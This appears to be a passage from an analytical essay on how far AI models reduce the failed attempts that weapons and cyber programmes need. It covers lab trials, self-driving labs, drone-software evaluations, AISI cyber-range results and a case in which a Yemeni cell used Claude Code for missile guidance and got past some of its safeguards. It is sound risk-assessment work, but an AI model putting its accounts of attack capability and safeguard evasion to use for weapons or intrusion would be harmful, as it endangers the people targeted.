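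### Wrong advice or missing skill?

Some commentators took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 were just not good enough. The transcripts of what participants asked, and what the models answered, offer a way to separate these explanations. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of them, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans' *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

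Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on one part of one task, where participants had to choose an approach on a computer before starting the hands-on work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got that far. The original results counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choice, but only 12 went on to succeed, so hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right. They found from the laboratory notebooks that 31 of the 60 had made their last attempt with an approach that could not work. Of the other 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate of the hands-on work could be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied.

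Their numbers also allow a rough comparison of the two obstacles.

| Situation | Successes among the 60 |
|---|---|
| What happened | 12 |
| Everyone has a workable approach, and 41% of them succeed at the hands-on work | 25 |
| People make the same choices, but the hands-on work never fails | 29 |

Removing either obstacle would have roughly doubled the number of successes. The figure of 25 is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge. Even so, the trial gives much less support to the tacit-knowledge explanation than it first seemed to. More than half of these people had an unsound approach, like the group in the earlier example.

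Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach failed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn this kind of work better by watching than by reading. They had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. Videos can apparently teach some of the skill that practitioners acquire through apprenticeship, though two of the other tasks proved much harder than the organisers had expected.

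The transcript analysis covers only one decision and counts only people with AI, so it does not show whether people without AI chose better or worse. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but requested the right materials at about the same rate. The same generous counting may have distorted that comparison.

In the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models heavily did no better than people who used them little. A participant who could not tell good advice from bad would have gained little by asking for more. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that they were missing something.

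The effect on a funded group depends on its staff. Someone trained in the field would probably have noticed many of the bad choices before anyone started work. A trained team would therefore waste few attempts on this kind of wrong advice, but it would also have needed little help with the choice. A rich group without trained staff would have been in much the same position as the novices, except that it could have afforded to repeat the mistake more times.

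Newer models should give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and answer badly written questions better. Joe Torres of Active Site likewise told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong details. If so, novices may gain more than trained people, because novices could not correct the errors themselves. But these findings are about the models' answers, and nobody has yet published a trial in which people do the same work with the newer models' advice.

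### Higher scores on paper

OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and where one of the trial's senior authors worked at the time. The novices in Active Site's trial could use o3 throughout, but it gave them no significant help in finishing the core sequence.

A second comparison suggests that some of a model's capability is lost when people use it. In a study by the research division of the company Scale AI, reported by Hindustan Times, biology novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%. That beat the experts' 22%, but someone who copied the answers of one of the latest models would have done about twice as well, on a par with teams of top human virologists. Part of this gap may be because the novices used older models, but part is probably because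 people asked poor questions or rejected correct answers.

Trained people should lose less of it because they can judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why other studies, in which researchers worked with AI, found it more helpful than theirs did. Within their own trial, they found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but this is weak evidence because they recruited only beginners and could test this in only one task.

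The scores are also a weaker guide to an attempt's chance of success than they appear to be. Experts who get 22% on the test still run successful experiments, because at work they can look things up, ask a colleague and try again. A model that scores 60% might help such a person a lot or very little, depending on how often their failures come from not knowing an answer.

Some published scores cover only part of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, counts 279 questions, fewer than the 322 in the news report, perhaps because the test was revised. It leaves out the 172 that require images and warns against treating its results as performance on the whole test. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, so these were about as hard for them as the rest. But images matter in a laboratory, where people often have to judge by sight whether something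 has gone wrong. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, which makes it safer to use but means that its link to weapons work has to be inferred.

### Trained people with stronger models

Anthropic has tested its models with biologists, the kind of people a funded group would employ. In these trials, biologists using the models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than those who had only the internet, Hindustan Times reports. But every protocol contained critical errors that would have made a real experiment fail. One evaluator said the model Mythos had suggested steps that would guarantee failure.

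Every plan in Anthropic's June 2026 harmful-scenario trial with Mythos 5 had critical gaps, which fits this pattern. Generalists did best in the plant-disease exercise with the same model. Each team in that exercise had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the resulting plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model.

The time estimates are impressive but hard to interpret. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimates imply that planning was 20 to 48 times as fast. In the later exercise with Mythos 5.2, a newer model, graders estimated the work at only 15 working days. It would be odd if the newer model saved less time, so the difference presumably comes from the scenarios and the graders. Such estimates can support the claim that a model saves weeks of planning, but we can learn little from comparing them across exercises.

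A team would also not save those weeks on every attempt. It needs a full plan before the first one, but after a failure it usually revises the plan it has. The largest saving therefore comes once, unless the failure forces the team to start again with a different approach. Fast planning would then help a great deal, because the team could abandon a bad idea without spending as long on a new plan.

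The finding that every plan had critical gaps is less reassuring about a group that can try repeatedly than about one that gets a single try. Suppose a plan has four fatal flaws, and each failed attempt exposes one, which the team then corrects. The team succeeds on its fifth attempt. If AI had helped it write a plan with only two flaws, it would succeed on its third. A grader would reject both plans, but AI would have saved the team two of its five attempts. Graders could estimate this saving better by counting the flaws and judging how hard each is to find than by judging only whether the plan would work.

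AI could equally produce plans with fewer flaws that are harder to find. If each of two subtle flaws takes three attempts to find, a group will make seven attempts in all, compared with five for a group whose plan has four obvious flaws that each take one attempt to find. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5 presents invented quantities as confidently as real ones, which suggests that this could happen, but published results do not show whether it does.

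The harmful-scenario trial also had only five teams. Even if 40% of such plans had no critical gaps, there would be about an 8% chance that all five plans had at least one. The same result appeared in several of Anthropic's trials, which is stronger evidence than any single trial, but Anthropic designed them all and made the models.

It is also unclear whose skill the exercises measured. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether AI makes the most difference for people with laboratory experience or for "AI power users" who are skilled at using models. Every team in the plant-disease exercise had both kinds of skill, so the results cannot separate their effects. If skill with models matters more, a well-funded group can hire for it openly, since people with that skill hold ordinary jobs at many companies, whereas experienced weapons scientists are scarce and often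 under observation.

### The trial nobody has published

Anthropic's exercises involved trained people using strong models, but they assessed plans rather than laboratory work. Active Site's trial involved physical laboratory work and allowed unlimited attempts, but its participants were novices using 2025 models. No public trial appears to have given a funded expert team repeated laboratory attempts with and without AI. Large laboratory trials with 2026 models also seem to have no public results yet, even for novices. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026.

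Trials like Active Site's are difficult to run partly because of the money required, but more because of the time they take. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two well-known written biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). The trial took four people's full attention for more than a year, and in the six months before its results came out, developers released four new leading models with better biological capabilities.

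Experts are also expensive to recruit, and a trial would need many attempts to detect a moderate improvement. If a team succeeds in 30% of its attempts and AI raises this to 40%, researchers would need about 350 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The real number would be higher because attempts by the same team are not independent. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take only about 90 attempts in each group, but that is still a lot of skilled work if each attempt takes weeks.

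The law also limits what researchers can test. According to Hindustan Times, making the components of a biological weapon to measure AI's contribution would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Publicly disclosed experiments have therefore not shown whether AI helps people make real pathogens, which may behave differently from the benign material in Active Site's trial. Harmless work of similar difficulty could still answer much of the question about attempts, but researchers would have to count every try, as Active Site did, and follow the teams long enough to see what they do after several failures.

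## Whether computer design and automated laboratories replace physical attempts

Anthropic's exercises with trained people ended with written plans, but some legitimate research continues to physical testing. Software chooses what to try, a laboratory makes it, and researchers count how many of the attempts work. These projects concern medicines, materials and proteins, not weapons, but they provide the best public numbers on how far computing can reduce physical trial and error.

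Computing and automation could help in three ways. Software may select better things to try, so that fewer tries fail, which raises *p* in the cost formula. Machines may finish each round sooner, which lowers *t*. Either may also reduce the hours people spend on a round, which lowers *r*. "Faster discovery" can refer to any of these, and many projects combine them.

A *self-driving laboratory*, an automated laboratory in which an algorithm also chooses the experiments, is aimed at all three. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the software selects an experiment, turns it into instructions for the machines, analyses the data, updates its model and starts again.

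### Learning from eight scored attempts

One test that Anthropic runs with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, measures selection alone, because all the work happens on a computer. A model receives RNA sequences (RNA is a molecule closely related to DNA), each with a number from an experiment, but isn't told what the experiment measured. It has to predict the numbers for other sequences, then design new sequences to score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

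Dyno has given the same task to 57 people since 2018, all from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours at most, and the models had about two hours. Mythos 5's designs scored above the 75th percentile of the human scores on average, and one of its eight runs beat the best human score. Its predictions were above the 90th percentile. On this task, a model can choose candidates about as well as strong specialists.

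In the iteration condition, each model also received reports and scores from eight earlier attempts at the task by an older model, Mythos Preview, with instructions to improve on them. This measures how well a model learns from earlier attempts, much as a team does after a round of tests. Mythos 5 and several other models improved on every measure except overall prediction, where the effect was slight or negative. Anthropic suspects that they focused on predicting the best sequences and neglected the rest, which would make sense for anyone who needs only one good design. By September, Anthropic had found that the newest model, Mythos 5.1, improved on every measure, including overall prediction.

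The human baseline does not apply to this condition because the 57 people never saw earlier attempts. They would probably have improved too if they had, but nobody knows by how much. The models also had 24 hours instead of two and could process twice as much text, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time. A model with 24 hours and no reports would have been a fairer comparison.

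The test also covers only one round of learning, from attempts with exact scores. Anthropic calls it an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". MCNAIR wants Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups.

### What share of the designs work

A good score on a computer is only a prediction. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect only bacteria. They built nearly 300 of the designs and 16 worked, or about 5%, according to CAS, a scientific information service. Their preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, describes the work as the first generative design of viable bacteriophage genomes.

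Five per cent is better than it sounds, because genomes are harder to design than proteins. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* explains that a protein is a single self-contained strand, while even the simplest genome has several genes and control elements that must work together, and one mutation is often enough to disable the genome. Previously, there was little evidence that AI could design a working genome.

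But we can't work out from the ratio how many attempts AI saved, since that depends on how many the researchers would have needed without it. The effect of a 5% success rate also depends on whether attempts can run in parallel. A laboratory that can test 300 harmless designs side by side loses little time to the failures. A group with the same success rate that makes one attempt at a time, each taking a month, would need 19 months on average, and more than four and a half years for a 95% chance of success.

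CAS adds that as genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers must build and screen rises far faster than the cost of computing them. Success with a very small genome is therefore weak evidence about larger ones, and cheaper computing would not remove the need to build and screen designs.

Single proteins are easier to design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes experiments in August 2026 with binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) worked, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. Against one target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in a competition. At these rates, one success takes an average of 2.5 designs instead of 27.

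This comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because open competitions attract some weak entries, and a funded group would presumably hire people who do better than the average entrant. Still, the model's best design also beat the winning entry, so weak competitors cannot explain the whole difference.

Computing replaced physical tests here, but it also cost money. In one mode, the models could use up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each target, which would cost $7,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. If this avoided about 24 failed tests, it would save money when each test cost more than about $300. Attempts that occupy skilled people for weeks cost far more than that, so a rich group would save a lot of money if the success rates carried over to its work.

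These experiments also saved labour. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), who wrote the underlying paper for Anthropic, says that designing binders normally requires expertise in several fields and days of managing software. The models worked on 16 targets for 24 to 48 hours at a time, with no human input into the design decisions. However, he had first written the practical knowledge needed for such a project into their instructions. Some expert knowledge can evidently be written down, at least for work done on a computer, but someone who has that knowledge must write it.

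People and machines still had to make and measure the proteins. Adaptyv Bio, the company that tested them, argues that general models, specialist design tools and automated laboratories need to work together. It sells laboratory testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but its results support the point. A model chose the designs, yet nearly three quarters of them failed, and only physical tests could identify the failures.

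### The acceleration factor

Research on self-driving laboratories has a standard measure of better selection, the *acceleration factor*. It compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result:

acceleration factor = experiments needed without the algorithm / experiments needed with it

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published figures for the factor by which such labs reduce the number of experiments, and found a range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. At the median, a search that would have taken 60 experiments takes ten, or ten weeks instead of 60 if the laboratory runs one week-long experiment at a time. The factor counts only experiments, so any savings from faster machines or a smaller staff would be additional.

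The median of 6 usually comes from comparing an algorithm with experiments chosen at random, which is not how competent scientists work. A random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the best 1% of settings, and an algorithm with a factor of 6 would need about 12. Only one figure in the review's table compares such an algorithm with people, and it is 1.3. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature in a simulated process, and the algorithm needed ten. At a factor of 1.3, a skilled team that would have made 60 attempts would still need 46.

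That figure may understate what algorithms can do, because the simulation had only one variable, and Adesiji and colleagues expect people's intuition to fall further behind as the number of variables grows. They also describe a comparison with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists did better at first, with yields 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. On this evidence, the algorithm is more useful than a chemist's judgment to a group that can run 50 experiments, but not to one that can run only five.

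However, its improvement in results over random search peaked at around 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random search also finds good settings eventually. With ten variables, the peak would come after 100 to 200 experiments. A group that could pay for thousands would care less about the order of its experiments, unless it was in a hurry.

The published factors are also rather unreliable. One experiment on the toughness of mechanical structures gives a factor of 18 or 56, depending on how good a result the researchers require. Most of the benchmarks use old data instead of new experiments. Only about 40% of the 111 articles on self-driving laboratories in the review reported a direct effort to measure performance, and researchers with disappointing numbers may have been less willing to publish them.

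In Adesiji and colleagues' simulations, noise, meaning random variation between measurements, sharply increased the number of experiments the algorithm needed on the most complicated problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes biological work as noisy in this way, so a factor measured on a material that gives consistent results might be much smaller in biology.

An acceleration factor also applies only if a good result exists among the options. These algorithms mostly adjust quantities such as temperature or composition within limits that people have set. If no setting within those limits works, a better algorithm only helps the group find that out sooner, and it cannot identify what to try instead.

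### Six rounds with GPT-5

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had connected its GPT-5 model to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the aim as making proteins more cheaply in a mixture without living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, Ginkgo's machines tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round.

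*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the technical account. The laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds in six months, and the whole project tested about 36,000. The cost of producing a gram of the test protein fell to $422, 40% below the best published figure of $698. This is a saving on the protein and does not mean that the experiments became 40% cheaper.

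The project made nearly 30,000 attempts in those six rounds, an average of about 4,900 mixtures per round, but the researchers could use one round's results to design the next only five times. Automation multiplied physical attempts here instead of replacing them. That fits the view that AI leaves people with at least as many failures as before but makes each one cheap.

A round took a month on average, and the last three took about 20 days each, even though OpenAI says scientists can measure the results of this kind of reaction on the same day. Most of each round presumably went into preparing materials, working through thousands of mixtures and improving the process.

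The saving in labour is clearer. People mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, and Smith and colleagues say that materials cost more than staff in automated laboratories. This suits an organisation with money but too few specialists. GPT-5 also made few serious design errors, with fundamental flaws in only two of 480 plates, the trays that hold the samples. But a checking program had already rejected invalid designs, and the model produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some did not pass. Such a program catches only the errors its programmers anticipated.

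GPT-5's contribution to the improvement is hard to measure. Before the fourth round, the staff changed the DNA they were using, prepared one of the main ingredients better, and gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Costs and yields then improved sharply, but nobody can separate the effects of these changes. Nobody ran the same search without the model either, so the project has no acceleration factor. According to Ginkgo's press release, which ManufacturingTomorrow carried, the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. All its authors worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI.

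The results also varied with the protein and the equipment. The team tried one of its improved mixtures on 12 other proteins and got clearly visible amounts of six. The cheapest mixture produced about ten times as much protein per litre in small tubes as in the plates used for automated screening. An automated search finds what works for the product and equipment it tested, so a group that changes either may need many more attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that the laboratory work still needed experienced operators.

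### Which conditions money can buy

All this research had plentiful data or a cheap way to produce it, a quick and harmless way to measure success, and a well-equipped laboratory for any physical work. Anthropic observes that most recent discoveries with AI have come in areas where people can check the results relatively fast. A weapons programme would need much the same conditions to get similar savings.

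The laboratory is the easiest part to buy. Ginkgo sells autonomous laboratories, and computing time is widely sold commercially. A state can also build its own facilities. A covert group would have to explain its purchases to suppliers, but a funded group with competent staff could probably still obtain a lot of automation. A novice could not.

A well-funded group can buy only some of the data that design software needs. It can pay for computing and read published research, but that research mostly concerns medicine and other peaceful subjects. Results about how weapons perform are scarce, and the states that have them keep them secret. A group could produce its own results only by making the physical attempts that the software was supposed to save. In the comparison with 50 chemists, the algorithm needed up to 15 experiments to overtake them. At one experiment a month, a group could wait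 more than a year for that advantage, and a small programme might never make 15 comparable attempts.

A well-funded group cannot buy a quick and harmless measurement where none exists. Ginkgo's machines had one, because they measured how brightly the test protein glowed in each mixture. A weapon's success depends on whether it would cause harm in use, and limits on testing mean that a group can seldom observe this directly, let alone thousands of times. The group might measure something easier instead, but an algorithm improves whatever number it receives. If that number is a poor guide to the weapon's effect, better optimisation could make the group more confident in a product that does not work.

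A large acceleration factor at some steps may therefore reduce the total number of attempts only modestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme expects to make 60 attempts, ten of them at steps where all the conditions hold. A factor of 6 reduces those ten to fewer than two, so the programme still makes about 52 attempts, a reduction of 14%. If the conditions held for 30 of the 60, the total would fall to 35, a reduction of 42%. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for a real weapons programme, and the share of attempts that meet the conditions surely varies. It is probably highest in cyber operations, where the attempts are made on computers.

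A state that ran a programme for decades may still have records of what it tried and what failed, which could partly make up for missing data. Software could be trained on these records without anyone repeating the work. An established programme may therefore gain more from these tools than a new one with the same budget, although its old records may be incomplete or describe equipment that no longer exists.

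## Testing and learning from failure

Ginkgo's machines gave GPT-5 a number for every mixture they tested. Weapons tests seldom provide that much information, and a group learns little from a bare pass or fail. Suppose a team's attempts work 30% of the time. After a failure, it makes a change that has an even chance of raising this to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The team should then be about 63% sure that the change helped if the next attempt succeeds, and about 42% sure if it fails. A group that can run only a handful of such tests may never find out which of its changes mattered.

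A record of how an attempt failed is worth far more than knowing only that it failed, because it narrows down where the fault lies, as the checks in the seven-step chain do. The value of another attempt depends on how soon the test gives a result, how precisely that result locates the fault, and how closely the test resembles real use. Weapons differ greatly in all three. A programmer can run code again within minutes and read a log of what it did, while a state that tests a nuclear device may wait years for its next chance.

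### A failed rocket test in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on users the company had banned, describes the clearest public case of a weapons group taking a failed test to an AI model. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a target range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile variants. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, instead of human software engineers to develop guidance and control software. The members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

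The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members went back to Claude to work out why.

Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Its safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. It banned the accounts and shared information with public and private partners. But the ban did not undo all of the cell's progress, because the members had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

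Nobody outside the cell seems to know whether Claude's advice helped. Anthropic does not say what explanation Claude offered, whether it was right, or whether the cell fired another rocket. The cell asked Claude "within hours", but finding the fault could have taken months, if the members found it at all.

The answer may not have been easy to get. A flight can fail because of the software, the hardware or the assembly, and Claude could examine only the code and whatever data the members gave it. If the fault was in the code, Claude was probably looking for its own mistake. A review by a second copy of Claude helps somewhat, but both copies are likely to miss some of the same errors. An outside engineer is less likely to miss the same ones.

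Even so, unlike written tests and graded plans, the case shows a group with real hardware asking a model to diagnose a physical failure. Anthropic says the users in its weapons-building cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The Yemeni cell therefore looks like the kind of group that should gain most from AI, a competent team that lacks one speciality.

Other users in the same report worked through many versions without physically testing a weapon. One in China refined a proposal for an anti-torpedo system over many drafts, telling Claude to criticise each one as a hostile expert reviewer would. Another produced 12 versions of a software suite for electronic warfare. This feedback is quick and almost free, but it comes from a model or a simulation, so later versions may only fit the model's mistakes better. A model playing a critic is a poor test of whether a weapon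 would hit its target, but this hardly matters for the proposal, because its purpose was to win approval from human readers and the model can test that fairly realistically.

### Drone software and a fixed number of launches

Alongside the threat report, Anthropic published evaluations that measure how well models improve weapons software from one trial to the next. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a model writes flight software for a simulated small drone and launches it. The model then receives the kind of records an engineer would collect from a test flight, revises the software and tries again. Most tasks allow 12 launches.

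In one task, where the drone has to reach a vehicle, every launch counts towards the score, so a model does well only if it finds a solution early and that solution keeps working. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 20% of its 540 launches, Mythos Preview on 13%, Mythos 5 on 10%, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 0.7%. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, succeeded on 1.6%.

The formula E = 1/*p* gives an average of five launches per success for Opus 5 and about 140 for Sonnet 5. These averages combine nine levels of difficulty. Opus 5 succeeded 80% of the time on the easiest level, while no model consistently solved the hardest ones. The same model might therefore need only one or two launches for one problem and fail at another no matter how many it had.

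Opus 5 also worked differently from the others. It changed about 9% of its code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview. It also checked its software in its own rough simulation before using up a launch, which Anthropic thinks helped it waste fewer attempts. The smaller code changes probably helped too, since a team that rewrites a quarter of its code and then has a better flight cannot easily tell why.

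Anthropic did not measure uplift directly, and it acknowledges that "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware" when engineering has to work on a battlefield. It still calls the results a lower bound, because the models had no internet access and no human partner to help interpret the data. That description fits the software better than a whole weapon. Bad assembly never affected the simulated launches, and each one produced a complete record. A real test may destroy the equipment that would have shown what happened.

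### Cyberattacks at $168 each

In cyber operations the weapon is software, so a failed trial mainly uses up computing time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

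Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

At these rates, the first version needs an average of 3.3 attempts per success and the newer one 1.7. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need to plan for nine attempts with the first version and four with the newer one. The improvement at each step may have been small. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would correspond to a success rate of 96.3% per step and a 60% chance to 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would halve the expected number of attempts.

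Ten attempts are also a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The last column of the table gives the expected number of attempts at each end of the 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

| Range and model | Solved | Expected attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (first version) | 3 of 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 15 |
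| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 3.8 |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 15 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 1 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 1 | 1 to 1.4 |

The last two rows come from a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes it as a network with no deliberately planted way in and a security design that experts had reviewed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it every time they completed a run; the older GPT-5.6 Sol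 never did.

A median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A hundred runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost less than $17,000, so a state has little advantage over a criminal gang in how many attempts it can pay for. A larger budget would not necessarily have helped a group using GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model cannot find any way in, more attempts only add to the cost, as they do for the group with an unsound approach.

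Counting whole runs also leaves out the trial and error within each one. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. One successful run may therefore contain a great many failed attempts, which the model could learn from because the network responded at once and nobody interfered.

### When somebody is defending the network

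Real defenders interfere with attacks, but the test The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alert. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. The test Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody responded to incidents, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

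On a defended network, a failed attempt can end an attacker's chance to try again. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker succeeds in 30% of attempts, and that after each failure defenders have a 50% chance of noticing and shutting the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is then 46%. A better AI model that doubled the success rate to 60% would raise this to 75%. Without defenders, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed at either rate, and the better model would save only one or two low-effort attempts. A higher success rate is therefore worth much more to an attacker whose failures can be detected.

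An attacker can avoid some of this risk by practising on a private copy of the target's software. But few attackers can copy an organisation's entire network, and none can copy the staff who monitor it. Anthropic's threat report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware when it was detected. This gave the group quick feedback on detection by security products, but not on whether an alert employee would notice something odd.

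Some evidence suggests that AI models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra always solved a cyber range that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved, but it scored 52% for evasion, compared with Sol's 51%.

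Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, which ordinary users cannot do. That barrier may not last, since Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable ability during 2027.

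### Tests that are costly, conspicuous or impossible

Very little of this carries over to nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, lists a site to build and test a device among the things a country needs, alongside fissile material, specialists and money. A full test uses up some of the fissile material, and foreign instruments can detect the explosion. Foreign governments learned that North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell short of its planned yield. A state can avoid both problems by not testing, as Pakistan did for years after it could probably have built a device, but then it does not find out whether its design works.

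For chemical and biological weapons, a fully realistic test would itself be an attack, so a group mostly has to rely on substitute measurements. Aum Shinrikyo's biological releases were close to realistic tests, but the cult could not tell from them alone whether the product, the release or both had failed. A successful release would have given a much clearer result, but would also have started a police investigation.

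An AI model cannot recover information that a test did not produce. It could have listed reasons why Aum's releases harmed nobody, but the cult had few observations to show which reasons were right. The Yemeni cell presumably had at least some record of its rocket's flight, so the same model might have helped it considerably more.

### Skills that depend on testing

If tests are rare, the skills that people learn from them can disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made this argument about nuclear design in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, soon after the United States had stopped testing. They concluded from the history of how these weapons developed and spread, and from what designers told them, that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them.

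They conclude from this that if design stops and no new generation learns from the old one, nuclear weapons will in an important though qualified sense have been "uninvented". The documents would survive, but a country that resumed the work would have to reinvent part of it and would repeat some of its predecessors' failures.

An article in The Independent cites the American wartime project as an example of how written physics can badly mislead people about the effort involved in building a bomb. The project's physicists first expected the difficulty to be producing fissile material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

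Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge that covers whatever people can formulate "in words or symbols". A language model can easily pass on explicit knowledge that was in its training data, but most of what weapons designers have written is secret and therefore missing from those data.

The argument has a weakness that Spinardi himself later discussed. In *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (1998), he notes that the content and importance of this tacit knowledge are always open to dispute, and that people's positions tend to follow their interests. Designers who want testing to continue have reason to say that nothing else can train their successors. Their recollections are good evidence that judgement matters in the work, but weaker evidence of how long a capable newcomer would take to acquire it.

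### What a simulation needs

Countries that stopped testing kept their weapons and turned to computers, but they had a great deal of data to put into them. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied American weapons scientists, describes designers trying to train successors in a "virtual world of simulated testing" and going back to test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. Even with these records, he writes, replacing one glue in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team, because it could not set the weapon off to check that it still worked.

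This supports the objection that simulation replaces tests only where earlier tests exist. The American laboratories mostly used simulation to maintain designs that had already worked. A new programme would use it to find out whether an untried design works, with no test results of its own to check the simulation against. The team could use general physics to rule out many bad ideas, but not to find out which of its own simplifying assumptions were wrong.

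Simulation can reduce the number of test flights a team needs, but only up to a point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each version of a new missile has a 40% chance of being free of the faults that a simulation can reveal and, independently, a 50% chance of being free of the faults that it cannot. One flight in five then succeeds. If the team uses the simulation to remove every fault of the first kind, half of its flights succeed, and it needs an average of two flights to get a success instead of five. More computing will not reduce this further. The team has to improve the simulation itself, usually by running a test flight that gives an unexpected result and working out what the software left out.

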